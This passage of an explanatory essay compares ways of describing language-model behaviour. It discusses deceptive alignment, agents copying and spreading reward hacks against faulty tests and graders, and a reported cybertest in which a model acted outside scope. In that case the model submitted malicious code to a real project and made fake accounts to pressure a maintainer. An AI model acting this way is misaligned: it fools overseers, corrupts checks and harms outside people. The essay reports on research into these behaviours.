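| All later episodes, and the effect of scores on its parameters | Writes what the scorer wants until training ends | 1,000 |

Researchers call the behaviour in the second row deceptive alignment. The network doesn't have to care about scores for their own sake. Suppose, as an analogy, that aliens trained a human captive to predict their writing and operated on the captive's brain after every wrong answer. If they left the answer key in view, the captive might copy from it to avoid the surgery, without valuing good predictions.

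We can restate this without the words "goal" or "protect". Suppose a network represents events after training and predicts that low-scoring completions will lead to parameter changes that make some of those events less likely. If it chooses its completions based on that prediction, it will write high-scoring ones during training. Training is then unlikely to change it much, and its completions may be different afterwards.

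This still follows, so the argument doesn't depend on a play on words. But it is now conditional, and each condition needs evidence. Ngo and colleagues offer some evidence that models have the relevant knowledge. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training, and another test found that it could identify news articles too recent to be in its pretraining data. Knowing such facts is very different from choosing completions because of them. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing policies plan towards internally represented goals.

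They also argue that deceptive alignment would reinforce the unwanted goal, since that goal produces the high-scoring behaviour. This seems less certain, because two networks that write the same completions get the same scores. Scores alone therefore can't favour either a network that complies strategically or one that simply does what the scorer wants. Which one training produces must depend on something else, such as which computation the network learned first or can carry out more easily.

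### Is a predictor safe because it has no goal?

The third, more reassuring argument is that a language model only predicts text, so it has no goal and therefore no reason to harm anyone. *Dreams of AI alignment* also criticises "LLMs are predictors", especially when people use it to argue that a model only predicts human values instead of acting on them.

"Predictor" suggests an observer who has no effect on events, like a weather forecaster. More neutrally, pretraining adjusted the network to give high probabilities to the tokens in a collection of documents, so a program that samples from it will write text resembling those documents. Many of the documents contain the words of people who want things and describe how they get them. If the program also carries out commands that appear in the text, this resemblance doesn't prevent harm. Suppose that in some context, one document in 10,000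 continues with a command that deletes a customer's files. A perfectly accurate predictor will write such a command about 100 times in a million runs from that context.

Part of the argument still holds, because pretraining never scores a network on what its text brings about and so lacks one way of giving it goals in the world. Ngo and colleagues, however, leave open the possibility that goals could arise from pretraining alone, because the network learns to imitate people who have them. The argument is also out of date for any model that has had much reinforcement learning. That training makes models worse at predicting other people's text, so "predictor" describes only the first stage of their training.

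### Safe regions and attractors

People who distrust the vocabulary of goals sometimes prefer that of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that the semiotic physics post drew on. One proposal divides all possible prefixes into a safe region and an unsafe one, which contains the prefixes after which the model is likely to do something harmful, such as deceiving the user. Researchers would then study whether the model tends to stay in each region, whether one region attracts it from the other, and which pieces of text move it across.

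Safety depends on how a model's earlier actions change the probabilities of its later ones, which tests of single answers miss. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps, and a model is willing to carry out any given step 1% of the time. If its refusals are independent, the chance that it completes the plan is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. But if carrying out the first step makes the model certain to carry out the rest, the chance is 1%.

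But the new words are suggestive too. "Region" brings to mind a map on which nearby points are alike, but the prefix tree has no such map. Adding "not" to an instruction can move a prefix from one region to the other. The definition also makes one kind of explanation empty. Saying that a model deceived a user because it had entered the unsafe region means only that it deceived the user because it was likely to do something harmful.

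"Attractor" causes more trouble. In a dynamical system, an attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from nearby and doesn't leave. Some people have conjectured that harmful characters are attractors for language models, so that a long enough conversation will always end with one. No prefix recurs, so the conjecture only makes sense if we group prefixes into regions, here a safe one and an unsafe one. Let p be the chance per turn of moving from safe to unsafe, and q the chance of moving back.

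| p | q | Unsafe after 50 turns | Unsafe in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 4.9% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 1% | about 1% |

The unsafe region is an attractor in the first row and not in the second. Researchers would have to measure q to find out whether a real model resembles either row. Even with q = 0, an ordinary conversation would usually end long before the model reached the attractor. The table uses the same q everywhere in the unsafe region. A model that has told one small lie may be much more likely to recover than one that has been running a fraud for 50 turns, and in that case the two regions don't form a Markov chain.

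The usual reason for expecting an attractor is that a deceptive character can behave well for a while, whereas an honest character never behaves badly. One bad act therefore rules out the honest character. Good behaviour never rules out the deceptive one, but it does make it less likely. Suppose a deceptive character would behave badly in 5% of turns, and the network initially gives it a probability of 10%. After 50 turns of good behaviour, Bayes' rule reduces that probability to about 0.8%. On these assumptions, a conversation that has gone well so far becomes safer as it continues.

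### Markov chains instead of utility functions

The blog post *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* suggests thinking of a model as having probabilities of moving out of whatever state it is in, because models' preferences often seem to be weak. A weak preference shows up as an average over many trials but reverses under different conditions, whereas a strong one persists when the wording and context change in reasonable ways. The post's author spent about a year trying to extract utility functions from language models.

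The evidence about weak preferences is a good reason to doubt any particular utility function. But the Markov chain description is compatible with having one, because every language model forms a Markov chain when the prefix is the state, even one that pursues a single aim with complete consistency. The robot that always takes the shortest route to its corner also forms one. Neither this description nor a utility function over whole histories rules anything out.

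The post also cites the randomness of the models' outputs and the enormous number of states. Neither is evidence against a utility function, since the best policy under the usual penalty is random and a chess program can play to win in more positions than anyone could list. A reader made a similar objection and suggested a better explanation, that models don't act like maximisers because they learn from random text and fragments of behaviour instead of complete sequences of actions by a rational agent.

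A list of transition probabilities also has a practical disadvantage, because it gives no information about untested prefixes, whereas a correct claim about a goal would. The author seems to accept this and recommends very gradually expanding the range of inputs a model receives. That is sensible advice for anyone who doubts that a model's preferences are stable.

### Agents that copied a cheat

Two studies from 2026 let us compare the vocabularies on actual behaviour. In the first, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

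Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule were the same in both cases. The rows below come from separate experiments, so comparisons between them are rough.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
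|---|---|
| Only the problem and the rule | 7% |
| A working cheat, with no indication of who wrote it | 20% |
| A sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, but no cheat | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

Vaid considers two possible explanations, that the word "accepted" acts as permission and that the cheat supplies a working method. The second and third rows suggest that both contribute, and the sentence about acceptance had a large effect even with no method to copy.

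Someone who thinks models seek reward would have predicted that agents would cheat more once they learned what the tests would accept, and they did. But that person would also have expected few agents to copy a rejected cheat, and about a third cheated after seeing one. Someone who thinks models continue patterns would have expected this copying. They could also explain the label's effect, since people who see colleagues get away with something often do it too, but they would have struggled to predict its size.

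Of the models, only Claude Opus 5.5 behaved consistently with a stable goal of obeying the rules. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even this behavior may depend on the setting, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Dynamical terms such as "attractor" raise the question of whether cheating persists. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem spread from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second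 problem. An attractor would explain the 70%, but not the absence of cheating on the networks' second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheats have also spread when nobody planted one. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, a trick for exploiting the flaw spread through a shared library, and the agents used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. DeepMind's account refers to the agents' "early reluctance" and to "competitive pressure". McDermott would presumably have preferred to say neutrally that agents at first declined to use the trick, then used it after other agents had.

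### An attack the model called harmful

The second investigation followed a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

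In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate.

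| Way of describing the model | What one would have predicted on telling it that the target was real |
|---|---|
| It wants to finish the task and to avoid harming real people | Fewer attacks |
| It wants only to finish the task | Little change |
| It continues the text as some character would | Depends on the character |
| It has entered an unsafe region that it rarely leaves | Little change, especially late in a run |
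| It has some probability of each next token after each prefix | No prediction |

The result counts against the first row, because correcting the belief that the victims were fictional should have made a difference. Most people would use that row to explain a human attacker who sincerely held this belief. The result fits the second row, but a wish to finish the task doesn't explain why the model called the same attack harmful when asked, or why its reasoning so often included an excuse.

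The mismatch between the two findings is less puzzling given that they come from different prefixes. One prefix ends with a question about harm, and the other ends partway through a hacking task. The same network gives a probability distribution for each, and nothing in the formalism requires the two distributions to agree. That would also be true if the model had stopped attacking, so it explains how the mismatch is possible but not why it happened.

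The fourth row suggests a further experiment that varies when the model receives information about a real target. If earlier steps of an attack make later ones more likely, this information should have more effect before the first step than after the tenth. If the model gives no weight to the target's interests during such tasks, the timing shouldn't matter.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model's statement that nobody is real may not reliably predict what it would do if it stated that the people were real.
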